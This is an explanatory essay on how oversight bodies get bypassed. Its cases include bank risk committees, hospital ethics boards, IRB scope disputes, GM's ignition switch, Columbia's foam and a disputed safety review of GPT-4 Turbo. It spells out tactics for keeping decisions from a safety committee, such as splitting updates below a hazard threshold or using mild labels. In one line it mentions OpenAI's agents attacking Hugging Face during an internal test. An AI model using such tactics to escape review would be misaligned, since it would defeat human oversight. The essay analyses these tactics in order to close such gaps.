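They then measured each bank's tail risk, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk the following year was about 13% lower, which would reduce an average loss of 4.7% on those days to about 4.1%. An estimate that also used differences between banks put the reduction at about 5%. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

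A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, so the officer might be a sign of the caution and not its cause. Ellul and Yerramilli followed the same banks over time, which ruled out explanations based on permanent differences in culture. It did not rule out the possibility that a bank strengthened its controls and sold its riskiest investments at the same time after a scare. They concluded from further tests that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they thought that the officer's influence and the bank's own caution probably both reduced risk, and that the two effects were very hard to separate.

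The same study also found that banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade and did not catch up, which suggests that culture matters a good deal.

### Does it help to require a committee?

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required a risk committee at listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and a chief risk officer at those with at least $50 billion. This let researchers study banks that had not chosen to have a risk committee. *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied when the law passed. It also compared banks just above the $10 billion line with similar banks just below it.

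*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports the results of 120 versions of the analysis, using data from 2005 to 2018. Risk fell by a statistically significant amount in 3% of them, rose in 14%, and did not clearly change in the other 83%. The paper concludes that the required committees and officers had no effect on risk, though too few banks were near the $50 billion line to test the officer requirement with the second method. The question remains open because other economists who studied the same law have found that committees did reduce risk.

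A 2026 journal article by Stulz and colleagues helps explain the difference. It compared large banks that set up a risk committee before 2010 with those that did so later, when the law required it. The early group had lower tail risk afterwards, although their share prices varied more from day to day, while the later group showed no fall in risk.

Members' expertise made more difference than simply having a committee. Among the early adopters, banks where half the committee's members had relevant expertise had a ratio of non-performing loans to assets about a quarter of a percentage point lower than banks where none did. That gap is large, since the ratio averaged only about half a percent at banks with committees in 2006. Banks that waited for the law showed no such benefit.

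The findings conflict less than they appear to. Ellul and Yerramilli measured mainly how powerful the risk officer was, while the studies of the law measured whether a bank had a committee or an officer at all. A bank can comply with the law with only one experienced risk manager on its committee and a risk officer paid far less than its top executives. The studies also used different outcomes. Balasubramanyan and colleagues relied mainly on the ordinary daily movement of share prices, but a good risk committee might accept ordinary risk and concentrate on preventing disasters. Stulz and colleagues add that directors who trust their controls may reasonably decide to take more risk.

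The research on the law is the stronger evidence of causation, because Congress, not the banks, decided who had to change. But it measures the effect only on banks that had no committee until the law required one. Some of those banks may have been simple enough not to need a committee, and others may have set one up intending to ignore it. The early adopters chose to have committees, so their better results may reflect the kind of bank that makes that choice.

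The practical lesson for someone designing a safety committee is to focus less on requiring one and more on who sits on it and how senior its main source of information is. This advice rests on correlations. Nobody has yet tested it by forcing reluctant companies to appoint a powerful, well-paid risk officer and an expert committee, though those companies need them most.

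## How do hospitals decide what counts as an ethics or research matter?

A hospital's ethics committee will usually take a question from anyone involved in a patient's care, including the patient, whereas a bank's risk committee hears mostly from the chief risk officer. The ethics committee mostly gives advice. Hospitals that do research also rely on review boards, which can forbid a study, so researchers have a reason to argue that their project isn't research.

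In 1983, only 1% of American hospitals had an ethics committee, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). By 2018, about 86% of general hospitals had an ethics consultation service, in which a committee, a small team or a single consultant advises on particular cases. In a typical case, a family wants to keep a dying relative on a ventilator against the doctors' advice.

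### Must doctors ask, and must they obey?

In 1984, the legal scholar John Robertson distinguished two choices that a hospital makes when it sets up an ethics committee. The hospital decides whether doctors must consult the committee and whether they must follow its answer.

| | Following the answer is optional | Following the answer is mandatory |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting is optional | A doctor may ask for advice and may reject it | A doctor need not ask, but must obey after asking |
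| Consulting is mandatory | A doctor must hear the committee's view before deciding | The committee decides every case of that type |

*Clinical Ethics Consultation in the United Kingdom* explains that British health professionals need not use an ethics committee or follow its advice. Most American hospitals work similarly, and the American Medical Association (AMA, 2022) advises that nobody has to accept an ethics consultant's recommendation.

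Optional advice can still be hard to reject. American ethics services record most consultations in the patient's chart, so a doctor who ignores the advice may later have to justify the decision, especially if the patient comes to harm. A background report for the AMA lists "undue deference" to ethics experts among the dangers of consultation. Doctors may therefore keep cases from an influential committee, as Aghion and Tirole's model would suggest.

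Some hospitals require an ethics consultation in certain cases. *The Wide Variability in Ethics Consult Mandates* reports that 18 of 36 leading teaching hospitals had such a policy. The two most common triggers were a family's request for possibly inappropriate treatment, and decisions about patients who can't decide for themselves and have nobody to represent them. Other triggers were much narrower, such as posthumous sperm donation.

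One of the two common triggers leaves more room for judgement than the other. Staff can usually establish whether a patient has a representative. The other trigger applies only if somebody thinks a treatment may be inappropriate, and that person is normally the doctor whose decision the committee would examine. A doctor who sees nothing wrong with the treatment won't refer the case, and this doesn't break any rule.

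### Who calls, and how often

Ellen Fox, a physician and ethics consultant, led two national surveys of American hospitals. The first ran in 1999 and 2000 and was published in 2007. The second, reported in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021), sampled 600 hospitals in 2017 and 2018, of which 462 responded.

Formal rules now place few limits on access to ethics consultation. Every hospital with an active service reported that anyone involved in a case could request a consultation, up from 95% in the first survey. The share requiring the attending physician's permission fell from 9% to 2.4%, and the share requiring permission from the patient or the patient's representative fell from 24% to 0.2%. A quarter of services had to tell the patient or representative before starting, while 55% had to tell the attending physician.

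Even so, the median service handled only three cases a year in both surveys. The median was 32 in hospitals with at least 500 beds but one in hospitals with fewer than 100, and 14% of all services had handled none in the past year. Fox and colleagues estimated a national total of 68,000 case consultations a year, nearly double the earlier estimate of 35,000, with almost all the growth in large hospitals. American hospitals admit about 34 million patients a year, so that is roughly one consultation for every 500 admissions.

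Patients and families rarely use their right to request a consultation. The same survey found that in 56% of hospitals they never requested one. One reason may be that staff misstate the rules. In Relias Media's *Survey*, the bioethicist Ana Iltis recalls several patients who asked for a consultation and were told that only an attending physician could request one. Iltis thought this might reflect a hospital's culture rather than its policy. Fox's team surveyed the person most involved in ethics at each hospital, who would know the policy but might never hear about a patient whom a nurse had turned away.

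The low numbers don't prove that hospitals miss important cases, because doctors and families settle many disagreements by talking. But consultations per bed also rise steeply with a hospital's size. Large hospitals treat more of the sickest patients, though that seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. A family in a small hospital probably has less chance of getting an outside view on the same dilemma.

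When hospital ethics services act, they often leave the choice with the people who asked. They recommended a single best course in 46% of cases, described a range of acceptable options in 50%, and made no recommendation in the rest. Only 8% of the people who did this work had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. About 19% of hospitals had a formal process for evaluating their service, down from 28%, so most would struggle to tell whether it was handling the right cases.

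### Lawyers, risk managers and budgets

An ethics committee also competes with other departments over who handles a case. Suppose a doctor wants to stop treating a dying patient and the family threatens to sue. The hospital's lawyers can reasonably call this a legal matter, and its risk managers, who try to prevent lawsuits and other losses, can call it theirs. The ethics committee would ask what is right for the patient. The lawyers and risk managers would also ask, perhaps first, what is safest for the hospital. That may be to continue a painful treatment, even if stopping would be better for the patient.

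Some hospitals bring the departments together. The ethics team at the University of California, Irvine included legal or risk-management staff alongside doctors, nurses and chaplains, according to *Characterization of patients requiring inpatient hospital ethics consults*. A lawyer on the team can correct a colleague who wrongly believes the law forbids an option. But the lawyer also has a duty to protect the hospital, and other members may struggle to tell legal advice from a preference for caution. A hospital could reduce this problem by having lawyers explain the law but not vote.

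Hospital ethics programmes usually don't cover business ethics. In *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals*, Danis, Fox and colleagues (2021) report from the second survey that the ethics programme covered clinical ethics in 97% of hospitals, business ethics in 26% and research ethics in 13%. Compliance officers and human resources staff often handle business questions instead, and Danis and colleagues observe that these offices tend to work separately.

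The survey asked about business ethics in general, so it doesn't show how many committees may review a budget. Still, an ethics committee that advises on one patient's ventilator will seldom have a say in whether the hospital cuts intensive-care nurses, which could affect hundreds of patients. There are decent reasons for this. Most committee members are clinicians who know little about hospital finance, and a committee that blocked one cut would have to find the money elsewhere. But this means that managers set the number of nurses, and the committee sees only the individual cases that follow. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a broader programme that also treats how resources are allocated as an ethics question.

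### A committee whose ruling has legal effect

In 1983, a presidential commission gave the states a model law on ethics committees, but only a handful passed one, according to the law professor Thaddeus Pope. Texas went further than most, and since 1999 its law has let a hospital committee help decide when doctors may stop life-sustaining treatment that a patient or family still wants.

The process starts when an attending physician refuses to follow such a request. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3162* (2023), which amended the older law, requires an ethics or medical committee to review the refusal and requires that the patient receive life-sustaining treatment in the meantime. The physician may not sit on the committee during the review, but the physician's colleagues may. If the committee agrees that the treatment is medically inappropriate, the hospital must try to transfer the patient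 to somebody willing to provide it. After 25 days, the physician and hospital no longer have to continue the treatment, though in most cases they must still provide artificial nutrition and fluids.

The committee's ruling allows the doctor to stop but doesn't order it, so a doctor who reconsiders can carry on. For a family that can't find another hospital, though, the ruling may be final in practice. FindLaw's *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive* reproduces a provision that protects doctors and hospitals from lawsuits, prosecution and professional discipline if they have followed the procedure.

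A family can ask a court for more time. Under this provision, the court grants an extension if it finds a reasonable expectation that another doctor or hospital will agree to treat the patient. The court doesn't review whether the committee was right to call the treatment inappropriate, so the hospital's own committee makes the final decision on that within the procedure.

Families complained about how hospitals ran these reviews. An analysis of a 2019 bill in the Texas Legislature reported that some hospitals had let relatives attend the meeting but not speak, and that nobody collected data on how often hospitals used the law. Families who challenged the law in court had mixed results. In October 2019, the state's Supreme Court declined to hear a case brought by the mother of a patient who had died. The Texas Medical Association described that outcome with approval in *Preserving Do No Harm*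 (2020). In 2020, an appeals court ordered a Fort Worth hospital to keep treating a baby named Tinslee Lewis while her mother's lawsuit continued, and Tinslee went home in 2022.

The 2023 changes came out of a dozen long meetings between medical and patient groups, some of which had opposed the old law. Families now get seven days' notice of the committee's meeting instead of 48 hours, according to the Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'*. The final period grew from 10 days to 25. Relatives may speak at the meeting and bring up to four other people, who can include a lawyer, but they and the treating doctors must leave while the committee deliberates. The procedure now applies only to patients who are mentally incompetent or unable to communicate.

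The legislature also tried to separate medical judgements from judgements about whose life is worth living. The committee "may not make any judgment on the patient's quality of life", but it must consider whether a treatment would cause serious physical pain that its benefits don't outweigh. Under the law, a decision on this ground is not a judgement on quality of life, though many people would say that weighing pain against a longer life is one. This rule probably helps committees more than families, since a family will find it hard to argue that a committee broke the ban if the committee can point to one of the listed grounds.

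It is too early to tell how the new rules work. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no reports from hospitals between September 2023, when the law took effect, and the end of that year. Hospitals have 180 days to report a case, so there may have been cases that they had not yet reported.

### The bishop and the hospital in Phoenix

In Texas, the hospital's committee classifies the treatment. At St Joseph's Hospital in Phoenix, Arizona, someone outside the hospital rejected its committee's classification a few months after the patient went home.

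In November 2009, the hospital admitted a woman in her twenties who was 11 weeks pregnant. She had pulmonary hypertension, dangerously high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, which pregnancy makes worse. According to her chart, her risk of death was close to 100% if the pregnancy continued. Her doctors called the ethics consultation team, which spoke to staff and read her records. The hospital and its owner, Catholic Healthcare West (later renamed Dignity Health), reported that the patient, her family, her doctors and the team agreed to end the pregnancy (*Bishop Olmsted Announcement*, 2011).

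Catholic hospitals in the United States follow directives written by the country's bishops. The directives forbid direct abortion in all circumstances. They allow treatment for a pregnant woman's serious illness if it can't wait until the child could survive outside the womb, even if the treatment will cause the child's death. For example, a surgeon may remove a pregnant woman's cancerous womb. Whether a procedure is allowed therefore depends on whether it counts as a direct abortion or as treatment for the illness.

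The hospital said the goal "was not to end the pregnancy but save the mother's life". It understood the directives to mean that staff should save both patients if they can and otherwise save the one they can. No treatment could have saved the fetus, since it would have died with its mother. M. Therese Lysaught, a theologian whom the owner consulted, also concluded that the procedure was not a direct abortion.

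Thomas Olmsted, the bishop of Phoenix, accepted that doctors should try to save a pregnant woman's life, but never by directly killing her child. "An unborn child is not a disease," wrote Olmsted (2010) in *Statement in Response to Abortion Performed at St. Joseph's Hospital*. In the cancer example, the surgeon removes a diseased organ and the child dies as a result. In Phoenix, on the bishop's view, the illness was in the woman's heart and lungs, and the doctors relieved it by ending the life of the fetus. He thought that made it a direct abortion, whatever the doctors hoped to achieve.

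The two sides disagreed about how to describe the act and who had the authority to describe it. They agreed on the rule and on most of the medical facts, so more evidence would not have ended the dispute. The bishop said it was his responsibility to interpret the Church's moral law in his diocese, and he would not accept disagreement on it. He offered to let St Joseph's stay Catholic if its owner acknowledged that a direct abortion had taken place, accepted reviews under the diocese's standards, and had Church-approved teachers train the staff, according to a news report reposted by Clerical Whispers (2010). The owner would not describe the act as a direct abortion.

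On 21 December 2010, Olmsted decreed that St Joseph's could no longer call itself Catholic. In his statement, printed in the National Catholic Register (2010), he described the case as part of a longer disagreement over Catholic care at the owner's hospitals. The hospital could no longer celebrate Mass in its chapel, but it kept its name, management and medical policies, and Dignity Health wrote that it "would do the same thing again". The bishop had the final say on whether the procedure was a prohibited abortion under Church rules, but he could enforce that ruling on the hospital only through its Catholic status.

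Olmsted had more power over individuals. Sister Margaret McBride, a nun and hospital executive who served on the ethics committee, had agreed with the decision. Olmsted told her she had automatically excommunicated herself, according to the National Catholic Register's *Hospital Stripped of 'Catholic' Seal*. She gave up her post as head of mission services in May 2010 and took another senior job at the hospital.

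This penalty could affect decisions at other Catholic hospitals. A committee member risks excommunication for wrongly approving a procedure but not for wrongly refusing one, even though the patient may die. Those who accept the bishop's reading would expect the penalty to prevent grave wrongs, while those who accept the hospital's would expect women to die because of it. Under either reading, committee members would be safer if the bishop and the hospital agreed in advance how to classify the most likely emergencies, because an emergency leaves no time for a year-long argument about doctrine.

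### When is a project research on people?

Ethics committees advise on treatment. A separate committee, the institutional review board, must approve many studies on people before they start. American law began requiring these boards in the 1970s, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The main federal regulations, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and many institutions apply similar standards to other research.

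A project can fall outside a board's review in three ways, according to a guide by WCG, a commercial review company. It may not be research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It may not involve a human subject, roughly a living person whom the researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Or it may be research on people that fits one of the exempt categories, which include many surveys, ordinary classroom studies and taste tests.

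The regulations do not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the federal office that enforces the rules, advises institutions in its *Exempt Research Determination FAQs* not to let researchers decide this alone, because of "the potential for conflict of interest". A researcher who finds that a study is exempt can usually start sooner and fill in fewer forms. In a fuller explanation from 2011, OHRP acknowledged that institutions want quick decisions and that the rules let researchers decide for themselves, though the rules do require the decision to be accurate.

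Institutions have followed the advice to different degrees. The Veterans Health Administration's *Guidance on Exempt Research Determination* (2014) bans researchers from deciding whether their own studies are exempt, so they must submit their proposals to somebody else. At the University of Oregon, researchers first assess their own study with a questionnaire, and then staff check the result, according to the university's *Exempt Review Changes*. This method uses what researchers know about their projects but leaves the final decision to staff. In 2015, federal agencies proposed an online tool that would have let researchers answer questions and rely on the result, but they left it out of the final rule two years later. The tool would have been fast, but its result would have depended on answers from the person who wanted the exemption.

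### The Michigan checklist

In 2003, Peter Pronovost, an intensive-care doctor at Johns Hopkins University, began leading a project in Michigan to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins to deliver drugs. More than 100 intensive-care units adopted a short checklist of precautions that doctors already knew, such as washing their hands, cleaning the patient's skin with antiseptic and removing catheters that the patient no longer needed. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero.

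The review board at Johns Hopkins had judged the project exempt, and the Michigan hospitals treated it as quality improvement, meaning routine work to make care better. After Pronovost's team published the results in 2006, OHRP received a complaint. In 2007 the office concluded that the project was research on people, that no exemption applied, and that the hospitals should have arranged for review. The team stopped collecting data in Michigan during the dispute.

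OHRP had a good case on the wording. The team had introduced a change in many hospitals, measured the results and planned to teach others what it learned, which is hard to distinguish from seeking generalisable knowledge. Oddly, a hospital could have introduced the same checklist without any review if it had not tried to find out whether the checklist worked, even though patients would have faced the same risks and doctors elsewhere would have learned less.

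In February 2008, OHRP announced that the Michigan hospitals could keep using the checklist and tracking infections, because they were now doing both only to improve care. It added that the original project would probably have qualified for a quick review by a single board member, with no need for each patient's consent. That weakens the complaint that the rules themselves would have stopped a life-saving project. But OHRP said this only after public protests, when the dispute had already held up data collection. In the final rule of 2017, federal agencies dropped a proposed exclusion for some quality-improvement work, so hospitals still have to judge what a project is designed to do.

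### The Facebook emotion study

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw. Some saw fewer posts from their friends with positive words, and others saw fewer with negative words. The company then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw less positive material used about one fewer positive word per thousand. All the users had agreed to Facebook's general terms, but nobody had asked them to join a study or given them a chance to refuse.

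Adam Kramer of Facebook published the study in a leading scientific journal in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on it at Cornell University. After a public outcry, Cornell said that its board had not needed to review the work. Facebook had run the experiment, and Hancock had seen only the results, never data on identifiable users, so the university had concluded that he was not directly engaged in research on people.

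Cornell's reading was defensible because OHRP's guidance doesn't treat a university as engaged in a study merely because an employee helps to write the paper. Facebook was not bound by the Common Rule because it was a private company using its own money. Each organisation had a plausible reason to leave review to somebody else, so no independent board had to examine the experiment on nearly 700,000 people before it ran. The journal that published it later printed a note of concern about consent. In October 2014, Facebook announced an internal panel to review sensitive research, but the company still decided which projects counted as sensitive.

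A board might well have approved the study, since the measured effect was tiny and companies constantly adjust what their users see. But it could have asked questions that nobody was required to ask, such as whether the sample included children or people with depression, and whether Facebook should tell users afterwards.

### Needless review and missed review

The Michigan checklist was judged to break the rules even though it posed at most a mild risk to patients, while the rules did not cover the Facebook experiment, which raised harder questions about consent. The Michigan decision depended on the project's purpose, and the Facebook decision on which organisation had handled the data. Neither test measures how much harm a project might do.

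Review boards also make ordinary mistakes in both directions. *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs* (Young, 2019) reports that researchers sometimes submit a study for review when it could be exempt, and sometimes claim an exemption for a study that needs review. Needless reviews are easier to find, because the board has a file on the case and a researcher who waits months for approval will complain. When a review is missed, the board has no file, and the people in the study may never learn that they were in one. Both the checklist and the Facebook experiment became known because their authors published them. A board that judged its performance by the complaints it received would therefore tend to relax its rules too much.

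A quick initial check by someone outside the project, as in Oregon, should reduce both mistakes. It would not have closed the gap between Facebook and Cornell, because each could argue that its own rules did not require review. An AI company that hires a contractor to test a dangerous model could leave a similar gap if its safety committee reviews only tests by employees and the contractor assumes that the company has approved the work. The contract should name the organisation that must refer the test to a safety body, and forbid either side from starting until that body has answered.

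## How does reclassification keep a decision from the safety body?

Reclassification means describing or measuring a decision differently so that it falls outside the safety body's scope clause. Someone on the staff can do this even inside a single organisation, with no gap like the one between Facebook and Cornell. The safety body keeps all its powers and nobody defies it, but its members never receive the decision for review.

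People who reclassify a problem can keep a decision from the safety body without meaning to. Investigators later reconstructed events at General Motors and NASA in detail, and many of the staff who gave a deadly problem a milder name seem to have believed at the time that the name was accurate.

### Ways to redescribe a decision

The simplest way to keep a decision from the safety body is to put the problem in a milder category. Staff can record a car that stalls on a motorway as a safety defect or as an annoyance to customers, and the category determines who deals with it.

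A narrower description can keep a decision from the safety body even if it is accurate. Suppose an AI company tells its safety committee that it is raising a time limit from ten minutes to twelve hours. The members may not realise that customers will be able to leave an AI agent working overnight with nobody watching.

Staff can also split a decision into small parts. Suppose the committee reviews any update that raises a model's hazard score by more than 5 points. Three updates of 4 points each would take a model from 70 to 82, and the committee would see none of them. The company could prevent this by comparing each update with the last version the committee reviewed, instead of the last version it released. The second update would then count as a rise of 8 points and go to the committee.

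A company may also label a release by its status, calling it experimental, minor or internal, and any of these labels may be accurate in some sense. But "experimental" usually means that the product may change or break, which has little to do with how many people can use it. "Internal" describes where a test starts, and an internal test can still affect people outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from one.

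A company can also leave the words alone and change the measurement, as JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank did with their risk models.

### Honest error, motivated judgement and evasion

An engineer who writes "not a safety issue" on a form may be making an honest error because she doesn't know a fact that would change her mind. She may be making a motivated judgement, where she has the facts or could easily get them, but accepts the first decent argument against a safety label because the label would delay her project. Or she may be deliberately evading review, choosing her words to keep the matter from the committee even though she knows it is within scope.

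The form would look the same in all three cases, so an investigator needs other evidence, such as what the engineer had read by that date and how she classified similar problems when little depended on the answer. If she described the problem one way to colleagues and another way to a regulator, that points to evasion. If she made an honest error, she should change the label once she learns about it.

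A bias may also show up across many decisions when no single file reveals it. If staff who mislabel decisions were equally likely to send one to the committee needlessly or to keep one back wrongly, the chance that at least nine of a set of ten mistakes would keep a decision from the committee is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. This calculation holds only if someone finds the mistakes by checking decisions at random. Accidents reveal missed referrals but almost never needless ones, so a list of mistakes taken from accidents would look biased even if the staff were fair. A real bias could also have an innocent cause, such as a badly designed form.

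### General Motors and the ignition switch

General Motors (GM) began selling the Saturn Ion in 2002 and the Chevrolet Cobalt in 2004 with an ignition switch that turned too easily. GM's specification required a turning force of at least 15 newton-centimetres. Early tests showed that the switch fell short, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway. A knock from the driver's knee could turn the key while the car was moving, which shut off the engine, power steering and power brakes and disabled the airbags.

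The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015) includes a statement of facts that GM admitted. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have stopped the airbags from inflating. Its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

Under GM's formal recall process, investigators were supposed to take a suspected safety problem to a weekly meeting of three people, one of them a company lawyer. If those three thought it might be a safety defect, a review committee considered it, and then three vice-presidents decided whether to recall the cars. Once GM had identified a safety defect, it had five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator.

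In November 2004, GM engineers opened an inquiry into changing the switch on new cars and recorded the problem as a non-safety issue. Before the problem reached the safety body, two committees that dealt with changes to cars already in production considered possible fixes, according to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), the investigation that GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas. A presentation to one of these committees in March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

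The label changed what these committees had to decide. A carmaker has to report and fix a safety defect, but it can decide whether fixing a mere annoyance is worth the money. GM's engineers closed the inquiry that March because none of the fixes made "an acceptable business case". GM also rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car. Valukas told the Senate that the committees debated cost because they had failed to understand the hazard (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). The committees were also in no hurry, and GM went on selling more than 200,000 of the cars a year, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

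GM's investigators took the switch to the weekly recall meeting in the summer of 2005. The people there decided it was not a safety concern, so the three vice-presidents with the power to order a recall never considered it.

### Who could have challenged GM's label

One manager, the engineer responsible for the Cobalt's overall performance, thought that suddenly losing power steering and power brakes could be dangerous, and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost. He hadn't thought of the airbags either. His colleagues overruled him, and in its account the Department of Justice mentions no right to take his objection to the vice-presidents.

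After GM told a newspaper that it did not consider the problem a safety issue, a writer for the Cleveland Plain Dealer found it "pretty funny" that anyone could pretend it wasn't one.

NHTSA could have challenged the label, but GM made the problem harder for it to spot. In February 2005, GM sent dealers a notice warning that the engine could stall. That December, it replaced the notice with a formal bulletin that omitted the word "stall". Valukas explained that GM treated the word as "hot" because it might suggest that the company should recall the car, according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). GM later admitted that a senior manager had left the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. Without the word, a dealer who searched GM's bulletins for "stall" also wouldn't find the advice. Only about 430 customers received the key insert that the bulletin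 recommended.

### Did GM's staff believe the label?

Valukas wrote that staff saw the ignition switch as a "customer convenience" problem because they did not understand that it disabled the airbags (quoted in GM Authority, 2014). There is some good evidence that they were sincere. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* says that Joseph Taylor, the Cobalt's quality manager, was driving one of the cars when it stalled and still thought of the problem as an inconvenience. Other GM employees had understood by 2001 that the airbags would lose power when the ignition was off, but the people deciding about the switch did not connect this to the problem.

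The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, rejected this explanation in a letter to Valukas. GM's engineers had argued that a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road. But in May 2004, six months before the first inquiry into the Cobalt, GM's own recall committee had recalled some Oldsmobile and GMC vehicles because they could stall. The group accused Valukas of omitting this recall and building a defence against criminal charges. It is fair to question his independence, because prosecutors addressed their 2015 agreement with GM to him and two colleagues as the company's lawyers.

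The earlier recall is weaker evidence than the letter suggests. GM agreed to it only after NHTSA had investigated for more than a year, and those vehicles might not restart after stalling. NHTSA also accepted at the time that a stall wasn't always a safety defect. A later recall is stronger evidence. In March 2010, GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. The ignition switch fault also cut off the power steering, but GM didn't reconsider how it had classified that fault.

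GM's ignorance about the airbags looks like an honest error. Its view that stalling was harmless looks more like motivated judgement, since GM could have checked it against its own recalls. GM deliberately removed the word "stall" from the bulletin.

In April 2006, the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. As a result, investigators could not understand for years why newer Cobalts had fewer airbag failures when the switch was apparently the same. In 2013, the engineer denied under oath that he knew of any such change. An expert working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took two switches apart and found the difference.

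By the spring of 2012, some of GM's staff knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags, so they could no longer honestly call the fault anything but a safety defect. They still kept it out of the formal recall process for well over a year while they worked out how to explain and fix it. This was closer to bypassing the process than to reclassifying the defect. GM announced the first recall in February 2014 and later forfeited $900 million to the US government.

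### The Space Shuttle's foam

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the Space Shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth. Columbia broke apart, and its seven astronauts died.

NASA's design rules did not allow the space shuttle's external tank to shed foam, but it had done so on most flights. In its 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board described how managers came to treat the damage as a "turnaround" problem, to be repaired by maintenance crews before the next flight, rather than as a threat to the flight in progress.

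In October 2002, foam from a space shuttle's fuel tank hit one of its booster rockets. NASA's photographic analysts recommended labelling this an "in-flight anomaly", as NASA had done with other known losses of foam from the same part of the tank. The label would have put pressure on managers to resolve the problem, or justify flying with it, before the next launch. At a meeting that autumn, a board chaired by the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, decided not to use the label and instead asked the team in charge of the fuel tank to study the cause. The deadline for that study later slipped to February 2003. NASA launched two more shuttles, the second of them Columbia, before the new deadline.

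The Columbia Accident Investigation Board linked decisions to reclassify anomalies to intense schedule pressure. NASA's managers wanted to complete a major stage of the International Space Station by February 2004, and an unresolved anomaly could have delayed the flights this required.

The label also affected what NASA did once Columbia was in orbit. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing, which the US military might have been able to take. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, stopped an early request after failing to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. To get the photographs, the engineers would have had to show that the damage was serious, which they needed the photographs to do. Managers accepted an analysis that predicted no danger to the flight, and they treated the strike as a maintenance matter. The investigators later concluded that a rescue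 by another shuttle might have been possible, though very risky, if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

Nobody has shown that the managers thought Columbia was in danger and hid it. But in an email during the mission, Ham called NASA's earlier reasons for continuing to fly "lousy", so at least one senior manager could see that the argument was weak. The best explanation is probably motivated judgement, helped by a long run of luck. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already described this pattern at NASA after the Challenger disaster of 1986. She called it the "normalisation of deviance", in which people repeatedly see a fault without a disaster and gradually come to think of it as normal.

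NASA's experience was weaker evidence of safety than it must have felt. Foam had not destroyed a shuttle on any of the 112 earlier flights. If the risk is *p* on every flight, the chance of getting through 112 flights is

$$(1-p)^{112}$$

This probability is still 5% when *p* is about 2.6%, or one flight in 38. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record was therefore consistent with a risk that no manager would have knowingly accepted.

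Several people could have challenged the label. NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but said little, and they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who wanted the photographs, wrote an email calling the refusal to seek them "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the mission's managers.

The investigators proposed a new technical authority with no responsibility for schedules or costs. One of its jobs would be to decide what counted as an anomaly. This would have taken that decision away from the people whose launches it could delay.

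### Did GPT-4 Turbo need approval?

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed risky models before release. In 2023, people at OpenAI disagreed about whether the board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4.

The dispute came up in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed the safety board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department told him GPT-4 Turbo did not need the review, SarkariForms reported. The journalist Keach Hagey had reported in 2025 that Murati had checked with the company's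 top lawyer, who denied giving that advice.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, to assume that this was true, and Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct. Because Schizer was answering a hypothetical, his opinion is not evidence that the release skipped review. Murati's and McCauley's testimony supports the narrower claim that Altman misstated what the lawyers had said. Even if he did, a model could still have gone through review after somebody corrected him.

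Reports of the trial also seem to have mixed up two events. The account of McCauley's testimony mentions a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, but TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* mentions a deployment there of GPT-4, an earlier model. The complaint about GPT-4 was that a release had gone ahead without the required approval.

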